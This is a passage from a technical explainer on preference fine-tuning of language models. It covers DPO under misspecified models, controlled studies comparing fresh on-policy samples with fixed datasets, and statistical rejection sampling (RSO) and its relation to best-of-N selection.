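One reason the source of the responses can matter is that people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 70% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, 70% prefer y₂ to y₃, and 70% prefer y₃ to y₁. No set of rewards fits this cycle. With a uniform reference model, β = 1 and uniform sampling, DPO gives each response a probability of one third. If the sampling distribution μ instead gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, DPO's optimum is 0.43, 0.24 and 0.32, so y₁ is the most likely response. With the same preferences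 but a μ that favours y₂ and y₃ in the same way, y₂ is the most likely.

A second cause is a policy that can't represent π*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO fits the implicit reward whose predictions are closest to the true preference rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can't represent the true reward, changing how often pairs appear can completely change the reward DPO learns.

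Their example has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and a policy with a single parameter θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for the best response, e^θ for the middle one and 1 for the worst. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. The table gives the DPO optimum at β = 1 with unlimited, correctly generated labels.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
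|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle with worst only | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Best with middle only | −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |

Making the middle response more likely than the worst requires increasing θ, which makes the best response less likely. If most of the data compare the middle response with the worst, DPO produces a worse policy than the one it started with.

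This can happen even when the comparisons aren't badly chosen. Suppose both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one source, which produces the middle and worst responses equally often. DPO then moves in the wrong direction whenever the source produces the best response less than about 12% of the time. With samples from the uniform reference model, DPO moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Among the policies this model can express, the one with the highest KL-penalised reward would give the best response a probability of 0.66.

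The reference model in this example has global coverage with C = 3, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' guarantee because that guarantee is useful only if the error ε is small, and a one-parameter policy can't make it small here.

It's unclear how badly misspecified real language models are. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it generally can't represent the true reward exactly. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. A policy with one parameter certainly exaggerates the problem.

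Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable term for each training response to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The improvement fits their diagnosis, but the added terms might also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in the labels.

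Changing the source of the responses doesn't always fix misspecification. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with the two-stage method of training a reward model and then optimising the policy. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent π*, the two-stage method finds the best policy available and DPO may not. Online DPO doesn't always close this gap, even with a sampler designed to bring it closer to the true objective. DPO has the advantage if the policy can represent π* but the reward model can't represent the true reward. If the policy and reward model have the same limitations, online DPO can outperform offline DPO and the two-stage method.

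Shi and colleagues also find an advantage for separate reward models when nothing is misspecified. In their construction, the reward depends on only k of d features. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can achieve an error of order k log d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the errors differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. This is a reason to train a reward model first and use it to label new pairs, but it doesn't bear on where the responses in those pairs should come from.

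Theoretical support for reweighting is also strongest when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood is then no longer the best choice in general, and that weighting each example by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution is optimal in some worst cases.

### Three gaps under one name

"Distribution mismatch" can refer to three different gaps in the same training run.

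The first gap is between the dataset and the SFT model. It is zero if the SFT model generated the responses, and may be large for a public dataset from unknown models. Rafailov and colleagues try to narrow this gap by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses.

This precaution changes the reference model but not the data. It also changes the target policy, because π* depends on π_ref. Suppose the SFT probabilities in the four-response example describe an unknown model that produced the pairs. The preferred responses would then be A, B, C and D in proportions of about 0.35, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.09. A reference model that imitated them perfectly would be closer to the original π* than the unknown model was, with 0.31 of its probability on C and D instead of 0.20. But D's probability under the new target policy would be 0.38 instead of 0.29, because the reference model already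 reflects part of the preference and DPO then applies the full reward on top.

The second gap is between the SFT model and the target policy. Sampling new pairs from the SFT model closes the first gap but doesn't affect this one, which grows as β falls. Liu and colleagues try to close the second gap with rejection sampling.

The third gap is between the dataset and the current policy, and it changes during training. A dataset sampled from the SFT model is on-policy only for the first update, while one sampled from π* starts off-policy and becomes on-policy if training succeeds. Only repeated sampling from the current policy keeps this gap closed. The gap affects how updates spread to other responses, including the squeezing effect described earlier. Under ideal conditions, however, none of the three gaps changes the optimum.

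### Improbable responses and the gradient

A different argument against off-policy pairs is that DPO can't learn from responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations in models that describe images, argues that as π_ref(y_w|x) approaches zero, the implicit reward β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) goes to infinity. The gradient weight σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) then goes to zero, so the pair has no effect on training.

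This holds only if the policy's probability stays fixed while the reference probability shrinks. In standard DPO the two probabilities start equal, so every pair begins with a weight of one half, even if the preferred response has a probability of e^(−200). At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05 only after the preferred response has gained about 29 nats on the dispreferred one, relative to the reference model, and by then the policy has learned a great deal from the pair.

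The other part of the gradient is, if anything, larger for improbable responses. Raising a token's score by a small amount raises its log-probability by 1 − p times that amount, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.99 when p is 0.01 and 0.1 when p is 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues are right that DPO has trouble making responses common when the reference model rarely produces them, but the reason is the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, if a response's reward is 3 higher than its competitor's, the target policy π* raises its log-probability by 30 nats relative to the competitor's. If its log-probability starts at −60 and the competitor's hardly changes, it ends near −30, and the model will still almost never produce it. Reinforcement learning with the same reward, β and reference model would have the same target policy, and so the same limit.

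## Experiments that vary only where the responses come from

The theory does not establish how much the source of the responses matters for real language models. Three studies from April and May 2024 gave the first controlled evidence. In all three, training on the model's own fresh responses usually beat training on a fixed dataset, but the studies explain the advantage differently. Later work has confirmed the advantage and traced part of it to the separate model that labels the fresh responses.

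### One loss with fixed and fresh responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO's squared loss throughout and changed only the sampling distribution μ. The offline version took its pairs from a fixed dataset, while the online version drew two responses from the current policy at each step. They ran both on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, where users choose between answers from two chatbots.

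A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters and relabelled every pair. The offline version trained the policy directly on these pairs. The online version first used them to train a proxy preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh responses. The policy and the proxy model each had 770 million parameters. A policy's score was the share of its responses that the gold model preferred to those of a strong fixed baseline.

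Both versions therefore had the same preference information. A proxy model adds no information about the gold model's preferences beyond what is in its training pairs, so any advantage of fresh responses must come from using that information better.

As training moves a policy away from the SFT model, its win rate first rises and then falls, because the policy starts to exploit errors in the proxy model or quirks of the dataset. Tang and colleagues therefore compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline version is unlikely to explain the gap, because they tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for it, but only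 one online configuration, based on settings that earlier work had tuned for summaries.

The fixed pairs were also less off-policy than most. The team had trained the SFT model on both responses from every pair, so the offline version started from a policy whose samples closely resembled the dataset.

### The same responses in a different order

Online runs may do better because they train on more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy model's labels, and trained a new policy on them from the same starting point. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, but training on them in random order worked little better than training on the original fixed dataset, except on Chat Arena.

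The online run and the shuffled run used the same prompts, responses and labels, so neither the variety of the responses nor the proxy model's labels alone can explain the difference between them. Shuffling destroys the match between each pair and the policy that learns from it. The match needn't be exact, since performance dropped only with more than a small amount of shuffling. This is compatible with the theoretical results on coverage, which mostly concern where training ends up with enough data, whereas the order of the data affects the path training takes.

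### Pairs from a policy that is already good

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training did worse because the fixed responses were too weak. They used policies that had gone through 4,000 steps of online training to generate both responses in each pair, and labeled the pairs with the gold model. Even after 20,000 steps, offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model, and the new policy was far worse than the one that had generated its training data.

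This appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' advice to draw pairs from an approximation to the target policy, although their experiments favour such pairs. The earlier example with four responses suggests how both results could be right. Suppose a strong policy answers only C or D. Its pairs show that D is better than C, but not that both are better than A and B. If DPO learns the ratio between C and D perfectly and leaves the total probability of A and B at 0.80, the average reward rises only from 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 1.76 for the target policy. The target policy still gives A or B 38% of the time, so its pairs would include the missing comparisons. Pairs from a good policy can therefore be useful if the policy still produces some worse responses.

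Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation. In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that produced the data, but the proof assumes that this policy gives every response some probability. A highly optimised policy gives non-negligible probability to only a small part of the possible responses.

Other experiments paired responses from two different policies. Pairing responses from the SFT model with responses from a policy after 800 steps worked about as well as the original dataset, with the better choice depending on the task. Pairing responses from 800 steps with responses from 4,000 steps worked much less well, even though the two policies differed clearly in quality. Offline training benefited most when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model or a policy close to it.

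Tang and colleagues conclude that pairs with an SFT response help because they are nearly on-policy at the start of training, which allows at least one solid improvement. But these pairs also train the policy to drop some of its current behaviors, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Good classifiers and good writers

The proxy preference models predicted the gold model's choice in about 70% to 90% of their training pairs, while the accuracy of the offline policies' implicit rewards peaked at about 70%. This suggests that offline training might improve if the policy became a better classifier.

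The results don't support this. Among the offline runs, accuracy on the fixed pairs correlated little with win rate. The online policies classified slightly less than half of those pairs correctly, yet they wrote better responses. Tang and colleagues suggest that an online policy never has time to become a good classifier of any fixed set, because the responses it trains on change as soon as it improves. Even on their own samples, none of the policies did significantly better than chance, though the target policy should, so the online policies were probably still far from optimal too.

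The team then replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on only the better of the two responses. Online training still beat offline training, except on Chat Arena. But with this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run, so the order of the data mattered only for the contrastive loss. A plausible reason is the squeezing effect, which fine-tuning avoids because it has no term that lowers the probability of the worse response.

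With larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled online data came much closer to online training on two of three tasks but still did not match it. The gap between online training and training on the original fixed pairs shrank more slowly. The larger models were trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

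Chat Arena was the exception throughout. Shuffling did little harm there, offline imitation matched or slightly beat online imitation, and the 3-billion-parameter policy did about equally well online and offline. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the preferred responses may be enough for this dataset. Its responses come from chatbots that are mostly much stronger than a small T5 model, so the responses would be unusually good examples to copy.

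### Changing the starting model and the data

Xu and colleagues tested DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the responses in SafeRLHF were unlike the model's own.

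The experiments tested three ways to improve on plain DPO: fine-tuning the starting model on SafeRLHF's safe responses, removing some of the pairs, and replacing the pairs with fresh samples labelled by a reward model. The last step was repeated for four rounds. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, an existing model trained for safety, and higher is better.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
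|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data. That explains only part of the rise, because fine-tuning on safe responses should make a model safer even without DPO.

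Filtering had a larger effect than the extra fine-tuning. It raised the safety rate by another 24 points without adding any responses, which put the rate above that of the first round of fresh sampling. The choice of comparisons in a dataset can therefore matter as much as the source of the responses. The second filter also made the model much less helpful, because it removed all the pairs that rewarded helpfulness.

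Iterated DPO reached 99.9% by the third round, but it changed more than the source of the responses. A learned reward model replaced the original labels, and each round used the latest policy as the reference model, so the policy could move further from where it began.

Fresh samples did not improve DPO's helpfulness, which stayed below that of the first SFT model. PPO was about as safe and much more helpful. It reached a helpfulness score of 4.47 when it started from the same further fine-tuned model as iterated DPO. Both methods learned from fresh samples and a reward model, so mismatch doesn't explain this difference. PPO may do better because it uses the size of the rewards, while DPO uses only the order of two rewards. The size could help when a single reward has to balance safety against helpfulness.

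On Anthropic's dialogues, fresh samples closed much of the gap between DPO and PPO. Under a separate reward model, DPO averaged 0.611, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterated DPO in 36% of comparisons and iterated DPO to PPO in 28%, and the rest were ties.

### When fresh samples make a model worse

Programming problems are a harder test for the mismatch explanation, because test cases can label the responses almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem in the APPS dataset and paired correct programs with incorrect ones. The table gives the share of introductory problems that a model solved in at least one of five attempts.

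| CodeLlama model | SFT | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterated DPO made all three models worse, even though the labels were reliable and most of the responses were fresh. On CodeContests, a harder set, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT. DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs reduced this to zero, and much of the model's output was meaningless code. Iterated DPO, with fresh samples, solved 3.2%, still far below the SFT model, while PPO solved 22.4%.

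Something other than mismatch must have contributed. Correct and incorrect programs often share most of their code, and Razin and colleagues linked such similarity to likelihood displacement. The pairs for the hardest problems also weren't fully on-policy, because when none of the five samples passed the tests, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

Tuning also mattered a great deal. The first version of PPO, which also learned from fresh samples and test results, solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems with the 34-billion-parameter model, less than half of SFT's score. Normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better each response was than expected) raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. On-policy training can therefore fail badly too. Xu and colleagues put much more effort into fixing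 PPO than into fixing iterated DPO.

### Where the best responses lie

Neither study explains why fresh samples help more on some tasks than on others. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested whether it depends on how likely the starting model is to produce high-reward responses. They built three tasks in which the true reward depended only on length:

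- **Min Length:** shorter responses are better, and the starting model rarely writes very short ones.
- **Mode Length:** the best length is the dataset's average, about 203, which the starting model already tends to produce.
- **Skew Length:** shorter is again better, but 95% of the responses in the preference data are artificially short, so the data differ greatly from the model's own output.

The team trained the policy against a reward model learned from preference pairs. To control how fresh the samples were, the team varied how many responses the policy generated at a time while keeping the update size fixed. When the policy generated 64 responses at a time and each update used 64, every update used new samples. When it generated 256, the last of the four updates used samples from a policy three updates old.

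Fresher samples gave faster progress and better results in Min Length. The differences were even larger in Skew Length, but there was almost no difference in Mode Length. This pattern held for PPO and two other algorithms. On AlpacaFarm, a simulated instruction-following benchmark, fresher samples also led to higher gold rewards for a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Samples can be used for more than one update. PPO did about as well when each sample was used eight times, probably because it excludes samples that have become too unlike the current policy. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples worked better when each sample was used twice, but got worse with heavier reuse.

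The same pattern held for the *negative gradient*, Tajwar and colleagues' term for the downward push on dispreferred responses. With fixed data, DPO beat fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone in Min Length and Skew Length, but the two did about equally well in Mode Length. Combining DPO with fresh samples worked best in the first two tasks, so each technique adds something the other lacks. If the starting model already favours good responses and the data cover them, imitating those responses can be enough without fresh samples or a negative gradient.

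### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises the *reverse* KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), as the derivation of the target policy showed. This divergence is *mode-seeking*, meaning that minimising it tends to concentrate probability on some of the good responses. Fine-tuning on reward-weighted samples from a fixed source minimises the *forward* KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), which is *mode-covering* because minimising it pushes π to give probability to every response that π* favours.

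Both divergences are zero when π equals π*, so the choice matters only if training stops early or the policy can't represent π*. Tajwar and colleagues compare a single gradient step of size η for a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Apart from a constant that is the same for all responses, log π(y|x) changes by

forward: η [π*(y|x) − π(y|x)]

reverse: η π(y|x) [log(π*(y|x)/π(y|x)) + KL(π ‖ π*)]

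In the example with four responses, a first step with η = 1 gives these changes:

| Response | SFT probability | Target probability | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.146 | −0.354 | −0.375 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.238 | −0.062 | +0.075 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.323 | +0.173 | +0.188 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.293 | +0.243 | +0.113 |

The forward step raises D most, because D is furthest below its target probability. The reverse step multiplies by the current probability, so it favours good responses that are already common. It raises C more than D and even raises B, which is already more common than it should be.

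The squeezing effect gives contrastive losses a tendency similar to that of minimising the reverse divergence, although they don't actually minimise it. Tajwar and colleagues also prove that lowering the probability of dispreferred responses can widen the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses faster than imitation does. They show that suitable data always exist for this, but not that it happens with every dataset.

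The theory explains why these methods commit quickly to a few good responses. It explains less convincingly why fresh samples help most when the best responses are rare. In the example, the reverse step leaves D, the rarest and best response, with less probability than the forward step does. The average reward is about the same after either step (0.94 against 0.95).

A simpler explanation is that fresh sampling lets the policy improve in stages. In Min Length, a policy that has learned to write somewhat shorter responses begins to sample even shorter ones, which the reward model can then score higher. A fixed dataset can't change as the policy does. This explanation also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that the order of the data matters.

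### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the Meta study *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and changed only how often the latest policy replaced the model that generated the responses. In the offline condition, the starting model generated all the responses. The same answer checker or reward model labelled the responses in every condition, so the labeller, one of the main confounds, can't explain the differences between conditions.

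They compared these runs with GRPO, which also uses fresh samples. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of maths problems, for the models trained on maths, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the models trained on chat prompts.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new generator every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
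| DPO, new generator every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The offline pairs were on-policy at the start, so offline DPO fell behind because the policy later drifted. Updating the generator every 10 steps worked almost as well as updating it every step, and on maths even every 100 steps was enough. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which slight shuffling did no harm. The chat results may partly reflect a reward model that favours long answers, although AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length.

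DPO matched GRPO on maths when it had reliable labels and fresh samples. Its loss therefore isn't inherently unsuited to problems with checkable answers, despite its weaker results in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems for which all samples were correct or all were wrong, instead of importing solutions from the dataset. They also had to change optimiser settings to stop DPO from suddenly diverging. Either difference might explain why DPO did better here, as might the newer model or the change from code to maths.

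Drift also limits other losses. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), three reinforcement learning methods trained on a fixed pool of maths answers all peaked after 240 updates, then got worse as the policy moved away from the one that produced the pool.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that the 2024 studies overlooked the separate preference model. Fresh responses need such a model to label them, but offline DPO doesn't use one. In tests on Anthropic's dialogues, a separate preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than a DPO policy of the same size, and was better at picking the best and worst of several new responses. It was also less prone to memorising noise. When the team flipped labels at random, only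 the policy could memorise them all.

They then used a preference model in offline training also. It estimated how likely each response in the fixed pairs was to win, and the policy learned from these probabilities as well as the original labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average win rate from 63.3% to 68.0%, while three rounds of DPO on fresh samples reached 72.7%. Better labels alone therefore closed about half of the gap. The other half is consistent with a benefit from fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues' results, which used the same labeller throughout, are also consistent with such a benefit.

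DPO on fresh samples relies on a preference model, which becomes a weakness when that model's training labels are poor. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO on fresh samples still had a higher win rate than offline DPO (54.4% vs. 49.1%). With 45% flipped, offline DPO's win rate was 37.6%, while that of DPO on fresh samples fell with each round and ended at 11.3%.

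## Rejection sampling with a reward model, step by step

Fresh sampling keeps the data close to the current policy, whereas Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), by Liu and colleagues, is designed to make the data resemble the target policy π* before training starts. RSO draws many responses from the SFT model, scores them with a reward model, and randomly discards most of them so that the rest should follow π*.

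### Rejection sampling in general

Rejection sampling goes back to John von Neumann in 1951. It produces samples from a distribution p that is hard to sample from, using samples from an easier one, q, called the proposal. It needs a constant M large enough that p(y) ≤ M q(y) for every y. The procedure is to draw y from q, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, accept y if

u < p(y) / (M q(y))

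and otherwise discard it and try again. The probability of drawing a particular y and accepting it is q(y) × p(y)/(M q(y)) = p(y)/M. This is proportional to p(y), so the accepted samples follow p exactly.

Summing p(y)/M over all y gives 1/M, the overall acceptance rate. One accepted sample therefore takes M draws on average. The closer q is to p, the smaller M can be. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) note in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* that the probability of accepting nothing in n draws is at most e^(−n/M), so M log(1/δ) draws are enough to accept at least one sample with probability 1 − δ.

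### The acceptance rule

In RSO, p is the target policy and q is the SFT model, which is also the reference model. Their ratio is

π*(y|x)/π_sft(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The smallest valid M is the largest value of this ratio, which the response with the highest reward attains:

M = exp(r_max/β) / Z(x)

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the acceptance probability:

π*(y|x) / (M π_sft(y|x)) = exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

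Z(x) cancels, as it did in the derivation of DPO, and so does π_sft(y|x). We therefore only need to sample responses from the SFT model and score them, without computing the probability of any response.

Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates goes to infinity, this rule yields samples from the target policy with an expected acceptance rate of

E[exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)], with y drawn from π_sft

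which equals 1/M. Here are the numbers for the four-response example at β = 1, where r_max is 3:

| Response | SFT probability | Acceptance probability | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.368 | 0.055 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.293 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.171 | 1.000 |

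The last column is the target policy from the earlier table. Each accepted response takes 5.9 draws on average. At β = 0.5, the acceptance probabilities of A, B and C fall to 0.002, 0.018 and 0.135. The average acceptance probability falls to 0.077, so each accepted response takes about 13 draws.

The only remaining unknown is r_max, the highest reward of any possible response. A language model has too many possible responses to check them all, so RSO has to approximate r_max. This is still easier than approximating the intractable sum that r_max replaced in the derivation.

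### The algorithm

With Liu and colleagues' default settings, RSO works as follows:

1. Train a pairwise reward model, like SLiC-HF's ranking model, on the human preference pairs. Its output, ρ(x, y₁, y₂), estimates how likely people are to prefer the first response.
2. For each prompt in the SFT training set, draw 64 responses from the SFT model.
3. Turn the pairwise model into a score by comparing each response with a baseline response.
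4. Accept responses at random with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where β = 0.5 and r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. Stop at eight.
5. Group the eight into four pairs and have the reward model pick the winner of each.
6. Train the policy on these pairs with a contrastive loss.

The human pairs affect the policy only through the reward model. Liu and colleagues call this source of pairs *rso-sample-rank*. They use *sft-sample-rank* for pairs of unfiltered SFT samples labeled the same way, and *direct* for the human pairs.

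Step 3 is necessary because the acceptance rule needs one number per response, while the reward model only compares two. If a baseline response y_b has a reward of zero, the Bradley-Terry model says that ρ(x, y, y_b) = σ(r(x, y)). Solving for the reward gives the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

r(x, y) = log[ρ(x, y, y_b) / (1 − ρ(x, y, y_b))]

where the baseline y_b is a random sample from the SFT model.

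A response's acceptance probability is the ratio of its odds of beating the baseline to the best candidate's odds, raised to the power 1/β. If the best candidate beats the baseline with probability 0.9 and another does so with probability 0.8, their odds are 9 and 4, so at β = 0.5 the second candidate is accepted with probability (4/9)² ≈ 0.20.

If the reward model followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the choice of baseline wouldn't matter, because changing it would shift all the scores by the same amount. But a pairwise model isn't guaranteed to be this consistent. A weak baseline also causes a numerical problem. If two candidates beat it with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, their scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and at β = 0.5 the first has only a 1% chance of acceptance when the second has the highest score. A difference of less than one percentage point, which the reward model may not estimate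 reliably, then largely determines which candidate is accepted. Liu and colleagues mention fitting the scores to all the pairwise comparisons instead, but leave this for future work.

Liu and colleagues also print a short Python implementation. It loops over the candidates, draws a fresh u for each, and skips the candidate with a `continue` statement if u ≥ exp((r − r_max)/β). It therefore accepts a candidate exactly when u is below the acceptance probability, as the derivation requires. Without the `continue`, the code would accept in the opposite case and would never accept the best candidate.

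If one pass through the pool accepts fewer than eight responses, the code removes the accepted ones, recomputes r_max from the rest and starts another pass. The highest-reward remaining candidate always has an acceptance probability of 1, so every pass accepts at least one response.

### Best-of-N as a limiting case

As β grows, exp((r − r_max)/β) approaches 1 for every response. At β = 10, the average acceptance rate in the example is already 80%. In the limit, RSO accepts everything and returns ordinary SFT samples.

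As β approaches zero, the probability of accepting any response except the best also approaches zero. Each pass then accepts the best remaining candidate, until RSO has the top eight of 64. Stopping after the first pass would give best-of-64.

Many papers on language models use "rejection sampling" to mean this limit. As Lambert describes it, the method generates several completions per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and fine-tunes the model on the top ones with the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 Chat used it in some form. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes it the same way, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses the term for taking the highest-reward response out of n. None of these procedures accepts responses at random, and the usual recipe has no dispreferred responses.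 Rejection sampling in the statistical sense is still used in *Ada-RS* (2026), a method for teaching models when to skip long reasoning. It accepts or rejects whole pairs at random, with probabilities that depend on their rewards, and then trains on the accepted pairs with DPO plus a fine-tuning term.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, while the target policy at a fixed β depends on their sizes. In the four-response example, best-of-8 returns C about 50% of the time, D 34%, B 16% and A almost never. These figures would be the same whether D's reward were 2.1 or 100.

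There is also a smooth version. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n responses and picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its distribution approaches the target policy as n grows, with a KL divergence of at most

log(1 + V/n)

where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the SFT model divided by its squared mean. For n = 64, this bound is 0.03 nats in the four-response example at β = 1 and 0.12 at β = 0.5. So if all one wanted was a single response per prompt, a pool of 64 would be nearly good enough here. RSO wants eight, which turns out to be much harder.

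### β as trust in the reward model

The reward model is an estimate, so the acceptance rule gives samples from the policy that would be optimal if the estimate were right. Liu and colleagues therefore interpret β as reflecting how much to trust the reward model, with a small β if the model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise. In practice, they choose β using validation results.

Doubling every score has the same effect on acceptance as halving β. An overconfident reward model, which assigns 99% probability to a preference that should get 90%, therefore has more influence on acceptance than one would expect from β alone.

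Work on best-of-N supports the idea that one can trust a reward model too much. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-N eventually gets worse as N grows if the reward model is imperfect, because the winner of a larger pool is more likely to be a response that the reward model overrates. In their GSM8K experiments, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the reward-model score kept climbing. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that soft best-of-N reduces this problem, especially when the reward model is poor, which is also when Liu and colleagues recommend a larger β.

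Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, separate the two effects of N. Let ε be how often the reward model puts two ordinary SFT samples in the wrong order. Then best-of-N's win rate falls short of that of a better policy by at most about

N ε log(1/ε) + (a term that shrinks as N grows)

The first part of the bound is the win rate lost by exploiting the reward model's errors, and the second is the win rate lost by not finding the better policy's responses among N samples. With the right N, no other way of selecting from SFT samples has a substantially better worst-case guarantee on win rate. The bound shows the direction of these effects but not much about their size, since at N = 64 the first part exceeds 1 even if ε is only 1%.

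Sriraman and Block also propose a safer variant, which draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows if M stays fixed. Keeping the top eight of 64, as RSO does when β approaches zero, amounts to this variant with M = 8. Keeping only an eighth of the pool is itself a form of regularisation, so Liu and colleagues' objection that top-k-of-N selection has no regularisation fits best-of-N with a very large N, but not this case.

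### Where practice departs from the theory

The theorem assumes infinitely many candidates. A pool of 64 changes the result in two ways.

First, r_max is the highest score in the pool, so the best candidate is always accepted, even if it is mediocre. In the four-response example, 3.8% of pools contain no D, and the responses accepted from those pools follow the target policy restricted to A, B and C.

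Second, RSO keeps eight of 64 responses, or 12.5%, whatever the theoretical acceptance rate. In the example, that rate is 17.1% at β = 1, so one pass through the pool is usually enough. At β = 0.5 it is 7.7%, so the first pass accepts only about five responses. Later passes lower r_max and admit responses that the exact rule would mostly have rejected. A typical pool has three D's, treated as separate texts with the same reward. RSO selects roughly three D's, four C's and one B, whereas eight draws from the target policy would include about five D's and two C's. In this case, RSO's samples are closer to the SFT model than β = 0.5 implies.

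The code also stores candidates by their text, so identical responses count once. Repeats are probably rare among long answers. When they are common, merging them discards information about how likely the SFT model was to give each response, which is one of the two factors in the formula for π*.

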